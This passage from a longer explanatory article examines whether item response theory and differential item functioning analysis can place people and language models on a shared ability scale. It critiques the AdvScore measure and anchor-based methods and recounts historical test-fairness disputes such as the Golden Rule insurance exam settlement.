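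Takayama and Shimizu's method, published in November 2026, combines two kinds of data about models. Some tests record only whether a model's answer was right, while others record the probability it gave to the correct option. The probability is more informative because it distinguishes a model that gave the correct option 90% from one that gave it 40%. The method uses the two-parameter formula for both kinds of data, and treats a probability of 0.7 as 0.7 of a correct answer.

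They tried it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, using records for 6,544 models. For 22 of these models they had both right-or-wrong records and probabilities, and the right-or-wrong records tended to give higher ability estimates. Much of the difference seems to come from the format. A model that always gives the correct option a 60% probability scores 0.6 per question when the data are probabilities, but gets every question right when answers are marked right or wrong. Differences in prompts and model versions may also have contributed.

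That study included no people, but Takayama and Shimizu suggest adding them in future work, using models' probabilities to make up for small human samples. The results for the 22 models show a risk in this approach. People's answers are usually recorded as right or wrong, so comparing them with models' probabilities could make the models look less able only because the answers were recorded differently.

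### AdvScore

Sung and colleagues applied IRT directly to adversarial tests. They wanted to measure whether a test is still harder for models than for people, and whether its items are good enough to show it. Their measure, AdvScore, starts from a two-parameter analysis of people's and models' answers together. The remaining steps are:

1. Select the people whose ability is above the human average, and take the mean of their abilities, θ(H). Do the same for the models to get θ(M).
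2. For each item, use the formula to calculate the chance of a correct answer at θ(H) and at θ(M). Subtract the second from the first to get the margin, μ.
3. Select the people who are more than one standard deviation above the human average, and calculate each one's chance on the item. The disagreement, δ, is the average distance of these chances from their mean.
4. Calculate the item's information, a²P(1 − P), at every ability, and let T be the total area under that curve. The item's discriminability, κ, is 1 − e^(−T).
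5. Combine them:

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

A test's AdvScore is the average of its items' scores. If an item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 1.5, and the two groups have abilities of 2 and 1, then μ is 0.245 and κ is 0.63. If δ is 0.08, the item's AdvScore is 0.37.

The area T equals a, so κ is the item's discrimination converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Sung and colleagues intend the disagreement term, δ, to penalize ambiguous questions, but they calculate it from the chances that the formula predicts, not from the experts' answers. If two experts have abilities of 1 and 3, and an item has a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 2, their predicted chances of answering correctly are 12% and 88%, and δ is 0.38. If the discrimination is only 0.1, as it might be for an ambiguous item, their chances are 48% and 52%, and δ is about 0.02. The penalty is therefore larger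 for the more discriminating item. Ambiguous items still get low scores, but mainly because low discrimination makes μ small.

Sung and colleagues calculated AdvScore for four adversarial tests, using ten models released between 2020 and 2024. For their own test, AdvQA, five trivia experts wrote 399 questions while watching how several systems answered them, and 182 remained after editing and live tournaments. The other three tests were TrickMe (quiz questions), FM2 (claims to judge true or false) and Bamboogle (general-knowledge questions that take two steps to answer). The abstract reports 9,347 human responses in total, but the main text reports 10,391 for Bamboogle alone.

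| Test | AdvScore | Margin (μ) | Disagreement (δ) | Discriminability (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

On AdvQA, the more able people were 17 percentage points more likely than the more able models to answer a typical question correctly. On Bamboogle, the models were 12 points ahead. When Sung and colleagues added models in order of release, TrickMe's score was the highest in 2020 but then fell sharply, while the scores for FM2 and Bamboogle had been negative since 2022. Adding models in this way helps show when a test is no longer especially hard for models.

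The ranking of the four tests is less certain, because different people took them. Bamboogle's human answers came from crowd workers, whereas AdvQA's came from both crowd workers and eight teams of three or four trivia experts. Stronger human participants would raise AdvQA's margin even if its questions were no harder for models.

### Why every item gets the same sign

AdvScore appears to show which items are especially hard for models, because each item has its own score. But the formula doesn't allow this. The margin on an item is the difference between the chances at two abilities:

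μ = P(θ(H), a, b) − P(θ(M), a, b)

If θ(H) is higher than θ(M) and a is positive, then a(θ(H) − b) is larger than a(θ(M) − b), whatever the item's difficulty. P rises with a(θ − b), so μ is positive. The terms 1 + δ and 1 + κ are also positive, so the AdvScore is positive. If θ(M) is higher, every score is negative for the same reason. Sung and colleagues' method forces the discrimination a to be positive, so all the items' AdvScores within one analysis must have the same sign.

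The published results largely follow this pattern. Every question in AdvQA has a positive score. In Bamboogle, some items have negative scores even though people did better on them than models did. For example, people correctly answered a question about the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered 45% of the time and models 17%, yet its AdvScore is −0.365. Sung and colleagues take such cases as evidence that raw success rates can mislead. A simpler explanation is that the more able models had higher estimated ability than the more able people across Bamboogle as a whole, which makes every item's score negative. One FM2 item in the appendix appears to be an exception, with a margin of +0.02 even though the test's average is negative. Other margins in the appendix also differ from those in the main text, so the figure may come from a separate analysis.

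An item's AdvScore therefore depends on which group is more able overall and on the item's difficulty and discrimination. It can't identify an item that is harder for models than their overall ability would predict.

A filter that selects items models fail can favor items that are harder for models than for equally able people, a property known as differential item functioning. Suppose people and models are equally able, but every item in a test is one unit harder for models. A model's chance of answering correctly then depends on θ − (b + 1), where θ is its ability and b is the item's difficulty for people. This equals (θ − 1) − b, so a model that was one unit less able and faced no extra difficulty would have the same chance. More answers to the same items wouldn't distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would need other evidence, such as anchor items that they have reason to believe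 are free of this extra difficulty.

### Do people and models find the same items hard?

A shared scale would be easier to justify if people and models found the same items hard. Several recent studies have compared how item difficulty ranks for people and for models, mostly using rank correlations, which are 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

The most direct comparisons use people's actual answers. In Zhou, Liu and colleagues' study of fraction problems, the correlation between students' and models' item difficulties ranged from 0.00 to 0.66 across eight model set-ups. They also cite a 2025 study by Liu, Bhandari and Pardos in which the correlation was 0.87 for GPT-3.5. The difficulty estimates in that study still had a root mean square error of 1.9 units, on items whose difficulties only ran from −2 to 2, so two sets of difficulties can rank items in almost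 the same order and still differ widely on the scale.

Comparisons of whole tasks, rather than single items, give similarly mixed results. *HUME* (2025) compared people with nine language models on 19 combinations of task and language, and found an average correlation of 0.52. The lowest, for Mistral Small, was 0.30. These correlations don't show whether the same items within a task are hard for both people and models.

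People and models seem to agree better on some kinds of language difficulty. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) studied garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong interpretation, as in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Every model's average accuracy across six versions of the task had a high rank correlation with people's. Larger models' ordering of individual items was also closer to people's.

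*The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. One model, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 17.8% of the puzzles that all three people missed and 46.8% of those that all three solved, with a steady rise in between. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people missed. This is consistent with a shared scale, since a much more able test-taker should solve many items that weaker test-takers miss. The researchers examined those puzzles individually but found no single explanation for Sol's success.

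Two other studies give less direct evidence:

- Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of models and compared it with school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps, and the lengths of questions and answers. Most correlations were weak. The highest were 0.56, for answer length on one mathematics test, and 0.49, for reasoning steps on another. On the first of those tests, the correlation with reasoning steps was −0.08.
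- Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school exam. The best overall correlation with official difficulties, which came from students' results, was 0.37.

The Brazilian result is the weakest evidence about a shared scale, because it concerns how well models can predict what students find difficult. A model could predict this badly and still do worse on the same items that students do. Kordi and colleagues' measures are also imperfect, because a question from a higher school grade may be easy for the students in that grade.

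Noise probably makes item difficulties for people and models look less correlated than they are. If the true correlation were 0.75 and each set of difficulty estimates had a reliability of 0.7 (where 1 means no random error), researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.52. But noise is unlikely to explain the whole range of results. The safest reading is that some of what makes an item difficult is the same for people and models, but not enough to justify assuming identical difficulties on a new test.

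Even a perfect correlation between item difficulties for humans and models would not establish the assumption, because the correlation would still be 1 if every item were harder for models by the same amount. Adversarial selection also makes the assumption less plausible. A builder who keeps only the items a model fails tends to collect those whose difficulty differs between the model and people, so agreement on a large unfiltered pool may not carry over to the filtered test.

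### Few models and near-copies

IRT estimates also depend on having enough test-takers, which is a problem when the test-takers are AI models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and many more items than human tests, and that models' abilities may cluster together.

Under the one-parameter formula, the standard error of an item's difficulty is at least 2/√N, where N is the number of independent test-takers. With ten models, the standard error is at least 0.63, so the margin of error is more than 1.2 units, larger than the difference in ability in the example above. With 1,000 test-takers, the minimum standard error is 0.06. Takayama and Shimizu found in simulations of the two-parameter formula that the error also shrinks with the square root of the number of test-takers, so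 halving it requires four times as many models.

In their simulations, adding 50 models with probability data to 100 models with right-or-wrong data gave slightly more accurate item estimates than adding another 100 models with right-or-wrong data. However, the simulations assumed that both formats have the same average for a given model and item, and the MMLU results suggest that this is often untrue.

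Running the same model many times is a poor substitute for having many models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro complete the 15 fraction problems 536 times, once for each student. The students produced 267 different patterns of right and wrong answers, while the model produced five, and 64.4% of its runs were perfect. If every run gets an item right, we can tell that the item is easy for this model, but not how easy. For the reasoning version of Gemini 3.0 Flash, whose answers varied even less, the difficulty estimates were too low by about six units on average.

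When Zhou, Liu and colleagues made simulated students' answers more varied by giving each student a description of the skills they had and lacked, the same model's correlation with real students' item difficulties rose from 0.24 to between 0.86 and 0.90. Some low correlations between people and models may therefore come from models that answer too uniformly for researchers to estimate difficulty well.

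Many models are modified versions of the same base model and tend to share its mistakes. Takayama and Shimizu warn that their error estimates assume independent models, so they can understate the error when models are related. If 100 models are versions of five base models, the real uncertainty could be closer to that of five test-takers than of 100.

In a joint analysis, the larger group also has more influence on the item difficulties. Sung and colleagues' Bamboogle analysis had 165 crowd workers and ten models, so its difficulties mostly reflect what the crowd workers found hard. With thousands of models and a few dozen people, the difficulties would mostly reflect which items the models got wrong. Neither scale would be neutral, and the larger group is often the one that was cheaper to test.

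Enough models have now taken safety tests for large-scale IRT, but the work so far offers little help in comparing models with people. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyzes the answers of 192 language models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. The researchers could predict a model's results on the full set from 1% to 3% of the questions, so comparing one model with another takes far fewer questions. Comparing models with people would still require human answers and evidence that the questions work the same way for both groups.

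## Items that are harder for one group at equal ability

A shared scale works only if each item is equally hard for people and models of equal ability. An item that breaks this condition has differential item functioning (DIF). In *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) define an item as having DIF if the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's group as well as on ability. A test without such items has measurement invariance, meaning it measures the same thing in the same way in both groups.

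A low score on an item does not prove DIF. The item may be hard for everyone, or one group may be more able, a difference that testing specialists call impact. The table shows all three cases under the one-parameter formula.

| Case | Person's ability | Model's ability | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for models | Person's chance | Model's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard item | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12% | 12% |
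| Impact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 73% | 50% |
| DIF | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% | 50% |

The last two rows have the same chances of success, so answers to this item alone can't show whether the model is less able or the item is harder for models.

An item can show differential item functioning (DIF) and still be fair. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, used language models to find words that predict DIF in about 42,000 items from American school tests. Many of the words were related to small topics the test designers had included on purpose. Similarly, items about negation might show DIF against a model that otherwise reads well but handles "not" badly. Negation is part of reading, so removing those items would hide a real weakness.

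### Two tests for a single item

The Mantel-Haenszel test compares the groups within bands of similar ability:

1. Estimate everyone's ability, usually from the whole test, and sort the test-takers into bands. Maeda and Lu used ten.
2. In each band, count the right and wrong answers from each group.
3. Multiply the people's right answers by the models' wrong answers, divide by the number of test-takers in the band, and add up the results for all bands.
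4. Do the same with the models' right answers and the people's wrong answers.
5. Divide the first sum by the second. The result, α, is an odds ratio, and a value of 1 means no DIF.

Here are invented results for one item, with 100 people and 100 models in three bands.

| Ability band | People right | People wrong | Models right | Models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 30 | 2 | 8 |
| Middle | 18 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
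| High | 16 | 4 | 36 | 24 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 50 | 50 |

People are 20 points ahead in every band but only four points ahead overall, because most of the models are in the high band. Dividing the first sum, 12.87, by the second, 5.20, gives an α of 2.47. At the same measured ability, a person's odds of answering correctly are about two and a half times a model's.

Test specialists usually report −2.35 × ln(α), which is −2.13 here. By the convention Maeda and Lu describe, an absolute value below 1 is negligible, and one of at least 1.5 is large if it is also significantly greater than 1. This estimate has a standard error of 0.85, so it counts only as intermediate. With three times as many test-takers in every cell, it would count as large. Maeda and Lu say the analysis needs at least hundreds of test-takers per group for each item, a number that is hard to reach when the group consists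 of independent AI models.

Logistic regression does the same job with an equation:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

S is measured ability, and G is 0 for people and 1 for models. The analyst first fits the equation with only β₀ and β₁, then adds β₂, then β₃, and checks each time whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain. If adding β₂ improves the fit, the item has uniform DIF, meaning the difference in log-odds is the same at every ability. If adding β₃ improves it, the difference changes with ability. Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) checked for uniform DIF in a university test written by GPT-4o and flagged two items for review.

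With the bands numbered 0, 1 and 2, the example gives a β₁ of about 0.87, a β₂ of about −0.90 and a β₃ close to zero. The two methods agree, since e^0.90 is 2.46, almost the same as α.

Both methods match people with models by their scores, but the items behind those scores may themselves have DIF. If every item were one unit harder for models, a model in the same score band as a person would be more able than that person, and no single item would look unusual. Chen and colleagues list both methods among those that need some items already known to be free of DIF.

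### Why answers alone cannot settle it

The problem becomes exact if we add a term for DIF to the one-parameter formula:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b + γG

As before, θ is ability, b is difficulty, and G is 0 for people and 1 for models. The new term, γ (gamma), is the item's DIF. If γ is negative, the item is harder for models than for equally able people.

Now lower every model's ability by some amount c, and raise γ by c on every item. The log-odds for a model become

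(θ − c) − b + (γ + c) = θ − b + γ

which is what they were before. Nothing changes for people either, because G is 0 for them. Every answer is exactly as probable as it was, so no set of answers can favor one version over the other.

Chen and colleagues prove the same result for the two-parameter formula, where each item's γ has to rise by c times its discrimination. They add that, with at least three items and very large groups, the answers determine everything except this shift. The answers still show how DIF differs between items. If γ is −2 on one item and 0 on another, the difference of 2 remains after any shift. Bechger and Maris (2014), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, define DIF by the relative difficulty of pairs of items, because the data can't determine the difficulty of a single item.

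Researchers usually fix the scale with anchor items, which they assume to be free of DIF. Setting γ to zero on even one item rules out any further shift. It also determines how able the groups appear. *A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) shows this with an invented arithmetic test. Pupils at the end of primary school and the start of secondary school answer three items: a subtraction, a sum that depends on the order of operations, and a problem with fractions. The last two items have the same difficulty relative to each other in both groups, but the difficulty of the subtraction relative to them differs between the groups.

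One analyst might use the last two items as anchors, assuming that most items don't have DIF. Another might use the subtraction, because it is the only item that pupils in both groups should find easy. Both analyses fit the data equally well, but with a pass mark set on the primary pupils' scale, half of the secondary pupils pass in the first analysis and about 10% in the second. Analysts therefore have to choose between them using knowledge of the items rather than the pupils' answers.

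Real tests can have several possible sets of anchors. Bechger and colleagues also examined 15 items from an IQ test that 424 twelve-year-olds had taken on a computer and 572 on paper. The items looked the same in both formats, but the relative difficulty of about 22% of item pairs differed significantly, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The items seemed to fall into three clusters within which relative difficulty was stable. People and language models usually see a test in formats that differ far more than paper and screen do.

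### What a filter does to the scale

Adversarial selection favors items with a negative γ, because the adversary model is more likely to fail them. In the earlier example of 100 items, the human had a 50% chance of answering each item correctly, while the model had an 82% chance on half the items and an 18% chance on the rest. If both have an ability of zero, γ is the model's log-odds minus the human's, which is about +1.5 on the first 50 items and −1.5 on the other 50.

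The filter kept about 9 items of the first kind and 41 of the second, and on a fresh run the model scored about 30%, compared with the human's 50%. An analyst who assumes that these items have no differential item functioning will conclude that the model is about 0.86 logits less able than the human (a logit is one unit of log-odds), when in fact they are equally able.

Suppose the builder had also drawn some items at random before filtering and given them to both the model and the human. About half would favor the model and half would count against it, so the model would score about 50%, like the human. With these items as anchors, the estimated difference in ability would be about zero, and the analysis would correctly attribute the model's shortfall on the filtered items to DIF. The random sample has to be large, because with 20 anchors answered once each, the margin of error on the model's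 ability is about 0.9 logits, which is more than the error the anchors are meant to correct. With 400 anchors, it is about 0.2 logits.

These random anchors each have DIF of 1.5 logits in one direction or the other, and only their average is zero. Using them therefore assumes that ability can be defined as performance on the whole candidate pool. If every item in the pool were harder for models, perhaps because of a confusing answer format, the anchors would be biased too, and that bias would look like low ability in the analysis. This could easily happen with TruthfulQA, whose unfiltered questions came from writers who expected models to get them wrong.

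TruthfulQA allows a rough comparison between models. GPT-3 with its standard prompt, which the questions were filtered against, scored about 0.9 logits lower on the filtered questions than on the unfiltered ones. GPT-J scored 0.25 lower and GPT-2 scored 0.04 lower. With the unfiltered questions as anchors, the filtered ones therefore have an average DIF of 0.6 to 0.8 logits against GPT-3, relative to the other two models. The same calculation isn't possible for people without separate human scores on the two sets of questions.

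### Why removing unusual items can make things worse

When researchers have no trusted anchors, they often use a procedure called purification:

1. Treat every item as an anchor and estimate the groups' abilities.
2. Test each item for DIF and drop the unusual ones from the anchors.
3. Estimate the abilities again with the remaining anchors, and repeat until none of them looks unusual.

With enough fresh runs on the same 50 filtered items, an analyst can measure the model's chance of answering each one correctly. When all 50 serve as anchors, the model appears to be 0.86 logits less able and should score about 30% on every item. The 9 items on which it scores 82% stand out most, so the analyst drops them. The model scores 18% on each of the remaining 41, so none of them stands out and the procedure stops.

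The estimated deficit has grown from 0.86 to 1.5 logits, although the true difference is still zero. The analyst would also report that 9 items favor the model by 3 logits and that the other 41 are unbiased.

Purification fails here because it treats the majority of the items as normal. Chen and colleagues instead propose choosing the ability difference that minimizes total DIF. Under the one-parameter formula, this is certain to work if more than half of the items have no DIF. In the example, however, a deficit of 1.5 leaves a total of 27 logits of DIF (3 on each of 9 items), while the correct answer of zero leaves 75, so the method would wrongly choose 1.5. *Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that would make the same error. It aligns the two groups' item difficulties using the Gini index, a measure of inequality from economics, and selects the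 alignment in which a few items account for most of the difference.

The majority rule is reasonable for school exams. Chen and colleagues note that an exam board typically wants to find a small number of bad items for experts to revise or remove. In Maeda and Lu's data, where the item writers had followed guidelines for avoiding bias, about 6% of the items had intermediate or larger DIF between boys and girls. A builder who filters against a model instead keeps the items that the model fails, and can end up with a test on which most items have DIF in the same direction. Bechger and colleagues also point out that, under the majority rule, the same item can count as biased in a test where items like it are rare and as an anchor in a test where they are common.

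### Anchors in practice

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used anchors in a large study of language models. Their groups were language versions of the same test, and the same models answered every version. They gave 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages to 102 models, and 400 MMLU questions in seven languages to 103 models. They then:

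1. Fitted the one-parameter formula separately for each language.
2. Ranked the items by difficulty in each language, and took as anchors the quarter whose ranks changed least.
3. Used the anchors to line up each language's scale with the English one.
4. Tested whether each remaining item was still significantly harder or easier than in English.

On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics problems and 31.8% of the MMLU questions showed DIF. The average shift across all tested items was 1.14 logits for mathematics and 1.50 for MMLU. Swahili had the highest DIF rate on MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest in mathematics, at 63%.

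These percentages leave out the anchors, which Dhar and colleagues chose for their stability. If the anchors have no DIF, the share for all the mathematics problems is about 36%. The models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for the strongest systems.

A more basic limit is that stable ranks can't rule out a shift that affects every item. If translation into Swahili made every problem one logit harder, their order would stay the same, and a comparison based on the anchor items would count the whole shift as lower ability. The study is good evidence that translation changes some items much more than others, but it can't show whether models are less able in Swahili or the Swahili version is harder throughout. Translation alone changed many items for the same set of models, which makes it doubtful that a test will work identically for people and models.

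*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* compares human learners with six chatbots on a high school chemistry test and a university entrance exam. Subject experts then examined the items flagged by differential item functioning (DIF) analysis to identify the kinds of task on which the chatbots did unusually well or badly. This is a good use of DIF analysis because identifying those tasks requires only the differences between items. A chatbot can do worse on an item than its overall score would predict and still be more likely than most students to get it right.

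### The case against giving human tests to models

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, argue that researchers should give up comparisons of this kind until they have shown invariance. A test for people is an instrument calibrated on a particular population, they say, and its scores may mean nothing outside it. A heart rate monitor attached to a robot arm might show zero, but nobody would conclude that the robot was dead. They use a formal definition from the psychometrician William Meredith:

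F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Among people with the same level of the trait, the distribution of answers must not depend on their group. A single item that violates this condition shows differential item functioning (DIF).

Sühr and colleagues' main example is a personality test. One item asks whether the test-taker "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness. The item's loading on that trait, a measure of how closely the answers follow it, was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 across the 100 times GPT-4 took the test. Open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers to the item and about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's.

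This comparison is weak because the 470 people differed in personality, while repeated runs of one model differ mostly by chance. One person who took the test 100 times might also produce a low loading. The analysis also had to leave out 18 items because GPT-4 never varied its answers to them. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable, but they report that invariance also failed when researchers gave a model different personas.

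Other studies point mostly the same way. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined human tests of sexism, racism and morality. Sühr and colleagues cite it as evidence that models' scores on such tests don't match their behavior in related tasks. That paper also mentions an exception, a 2023 study that found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models.

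Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires without right answers. Agreeing with every statement ruins a personality score but has little effect on a chemistry exam. For ability tests, the more relevant evidence is that people and models agree only modestly on which items are hard, which suggests partial invariance at best. Sühr and colleagues add that invariance may also fail between models. MMLU has nearly six times as many law questions as chemistry questions, so extra legal training could raise a model's average without making it more generally intelligent.

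The main opposing paper, *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, came first. In it, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers should adopt item response theory and adaptive tests, which choose each item according to the test-taker's earlier answers. They concede that people and models often find different items hard, and that AI may need its own "Machine Psychometrics". But they would estimate item difficulties from models' answers, and a scale for comparing models doesn't have to be invariant between models and people. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) takes a middle position, recommending that researchers use the principles of human testing but check each test's assumptions before giving it to an AI system.

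Sühr and colleagues also respond to the view that benchmarks have driven progress by ranking models reliably. They agree that rankings often hold when researchers rebuild a test from scratch, but only among models trained on the same data. People and models don't share training data, so a comparison between them may come out differently on another task.

Their argument is strong against reading a raw gap as a difference in ability, but much weaker against narrower claims. A hospital that wants to know whether a model or its doctors will answer more patients' questions correctly needs a fair sample of those questions and a reliable answer key. If some questions are harder for the model at equal ability, the patients who ask them will still get wrong answers, so those errors belong in the comparison. Researchers have to separate DIF from impact only when they make a claim about ability, and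 to do so they need anchors they can justify without relying on the scores.

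## How human testing handled items chosen by group difference

Developers of human tests were choosing items by how groups performed on them long before anyone used language models to filter items. They usually did this to narrow the gap between groups, and then disagreed about what the remaining gap meant.

### Boys and girls on the Stanford-Binet

The psychologist Lewis Terman published the Stanford-Binet intelligence test in 1916, building on Alfred Binet's work in France. By the mid-1930s, according to Time, testers were using it to score the IQs of about 250,000 people a year, mostly American schoolchildren. In 1937, Terman and Maud Merrill published a revision with two forms, L and M, which the Science Museum Group describes as an attempt at a more reliable and objective test.

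Terman and Merrill dropped items that were much easier for one sex, or balanced them against items that favored the other. They assumed that a large difference on a single item probably came from what boys and girls had learned or experienced, not from their intelligence. In *The revision of the Stanford-Binet scale*, McNemar (1942) analyzed the data used to standardize the test and found that boys and girls had similar average scores. The averages were similar partly because of how Terman and Merrill had chosen the items.

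Suppose a pool has 100 items. Girls score 10 points higher than boys on 40 of them, boys score 10 points higher on 20, and the two groups score the same on the other 40. Girls lead by two points on the whole pool. The test builder can change this gap by selecting items, even though nobody's ability changes. The gap disappears if the builder keeps only the 40 neutral items, or keeps those plus 20 items that favor each group. Dropping only the items that favor boys gives girls a five-point lead, and dropping only the items that favor girls gives boys a 3.3-point lead.

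Test answers alone can't show whether two groups score differently because their abilities differ (impact) or because some items are harder for one group at equal ability (DIF), so every test builder has to make an assumption about the groups or the items. Terman and Merrill in effect assumed that boys and girls were equally intelligent on average. They may well have been right, but equal scores on their test are poor evidence for it because the test was built on that assumption.

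### The Golden Rule settlement

In 1975, Illinois began using a new licensing exam for insurance agents, written by the Educational Testing Service (ETS). The Golden Rule Insurance Company and five people who had failed the exam sued ETS and the state the next year, claiming that the exam discriminated against Black candidates and tested things agents didn't need to know. The parties settled in November 1984, and ETS then had to publish results by race. The first full figures, for 1985, showed that 83% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates passed the life insurance exam, while 74% and 41% passed the accident and health exam.

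Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989), in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*, describe how the settlement required ETS to choose items:

1. Sort the items by the topic they cover, and apply the remaining steps within each topic.
2. Class an item as Type I if at least 40% of Black candidates, of white candidates and of all candidates answer it correctly, and if the Black and white rates differ by no more than 15 points. All other items are Type II.
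3. Use Type I items first, starting with the smallest difference between the two rates.
4. Use Type II items only when the Type I items run out, again starting with the smallest difference.

Both limits allowed for chance. For an item that 1,000 people had answered, they were about 37% and 20 points. The direction of a difference didn't matter, so ETS had to use an item that favored white candidates by 5 points before one that favored Black candidates by 10.

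Testing specialists objected that the rule used raw differences, which mix DIF with impact. Tesh (1990) points out in *Conceptualizations of test bias and adverse impact* that, by the same logic, a tape measure would be biased against women because they are shorter on average. To see what can go wrong using the one-parameter formula, suppose group A has an ability of 2, group B has an ability of 1, and three items cover the same topic.

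| Item | Group A correct | Group B correct | Raw gap | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, no DIF | 95.3% | 88.1% | 7.2 points | Type I, used second |
| Hard, no DIF | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 points | Type II, used last |
| Hard, but one unit easier for group B | 62.2% | 62.2% | 0 points | Type I, used first |

The rule puts the only item with DIF first and a fair item last. But if the two groups were equally able, every raw gap would be DIF, and the rule would correctly put the fairest items first.

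### The case for the settlement

Shapiro was Golden Rule's consultant, and Slutsky and Watt were its lawyers. They reply that the critics assume a difference in ability that nobody can demonstrate. They also say that the settlement does not rest on any assumption about the cause of a gap. In their view, if several items test the same material equally well, fairness requires using the ones with the smallest difference between groups. An exam that decides who may work in a trade, they argue, should not exclude more people from one group than necessary.

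They also attack ETS's preferred alternative, which was to compare Black and white candidates with the same total score and have reviewers examine any item with DIF. They correctly point out that this method can't detect a bias that all the items share, so ETS had to assume that the total score was fair.

Shapiro and colleagues argue that standard methods of choosing items can even increase bias. Suppose a test has 80 fair items, on which two groups do equally well, and 20 items that favor group A. Test builders usually prefer items that correlate strongly with the total score. The 20 biased items add a group difference to that total, so they tend to have the highest correlations, and a builder who ignores group membership will reuse them first.

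### What the rule did to the tests

The settlement's effect on real scores is disputed. ETS's president, Gregory Anrig, said in 1987 that the results so far did not suggest a higher pass rate for Black candidates. Shapiro and colleagues compared 1985 and 1987 pass rates among people with similar education. They found that the pass rate for Black candidates rose by much more than chance could explain, while the rate for white candidates did not change significantly. The comparison can't rule out that Black candidates in 1987 were better prepared.

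Their data on individual forms of the life insurance exam are also mixed. On six older forms of the general part, the average difference in correct answers was 10.7 points. On three newer forms it was 10.0, 9.9 and 6.8 points, but only 105 Black candidates took the form with the smallest difference. ETS gave its usual criteria priority over the new rule, which probably weakened the rule's effect.

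Education Week (1984) reported that the agreement would not make the exam less difficult, and the campaign group FairTest still described the result as "fairer, not easier" in *Ten Years of Progress Toward Assessment Reform*. That seems roughly true of the general part. But on what appears to be the state law part, white candidates answered 76% of the items correctly on the one new form, compared with 63% to 68% on three older ones. A testing company can offset an easier form with a higher pass mark, but a smaller gap between groups on easier items is weak evidence of a fairer test.

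The rule looked less promising when Linn and Drasgow (1987) applied it to the SAT, an American college admissions test. In *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction*, they concluded that it was ineffective at finding biased items. Tesh reports that only 25 of 85 verbal items qualified as Type I. The 40% floor also excluded many hard items on which Black and white students did about equally badly, so the rule could widen the average gap. Some versions of the rule did widen it in another SAT study that Tesh describes.

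Tesh tried the rule on four Georgia school tests that 1,807 students had taken, building new tests from only the Type I items. The gap between Black and white students' average scores shrank, but the new tests were less reliable and predicted later scores less well. Tesh found no consistent reduction in bias. Tesh applied the rule more strictly than it was applied in Illinois, where ETS could still use Type II items to cover a topic.

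In January 1987, Anrig said publicly that agreeing to the settlement had been a mistake. ETS had meant the rule for two insurance exams, but an Alabama settlement in 1985 had already set a stricter limit of five points for teacher tests, and legislators in several states had proposed similar rules for other exams. Anrig also rejected what ETS saw as the rule's premise, that bias is the main cause of group differences on items.

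The critics had the better argument about measurement, because a small raw gap doesn't make an item fair. The defenders' policy argument was reasonable if the items were equally good measures of what an agent needs to know, but evidence from other tests suggests that this condition is hard to meet.

### Freedle and the SAT

The third dispute began with items already on a test. In 2003, Roy Freedle argued in *Correcting the SAT's Ethnic and Social-Class Bias* that DIF on the verbal part of the SAT varied with item difficulty. Among students with the same total score, Black students did slightly better than white students on hard items and slightly worse on easy ones. His explanation was that easy items use everyday words, whose meanings vary more between communities, while hard items use rarer words that students mostly learn at school. He proposed giving students a second score, the R-score,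 based only on the harder half of the items.

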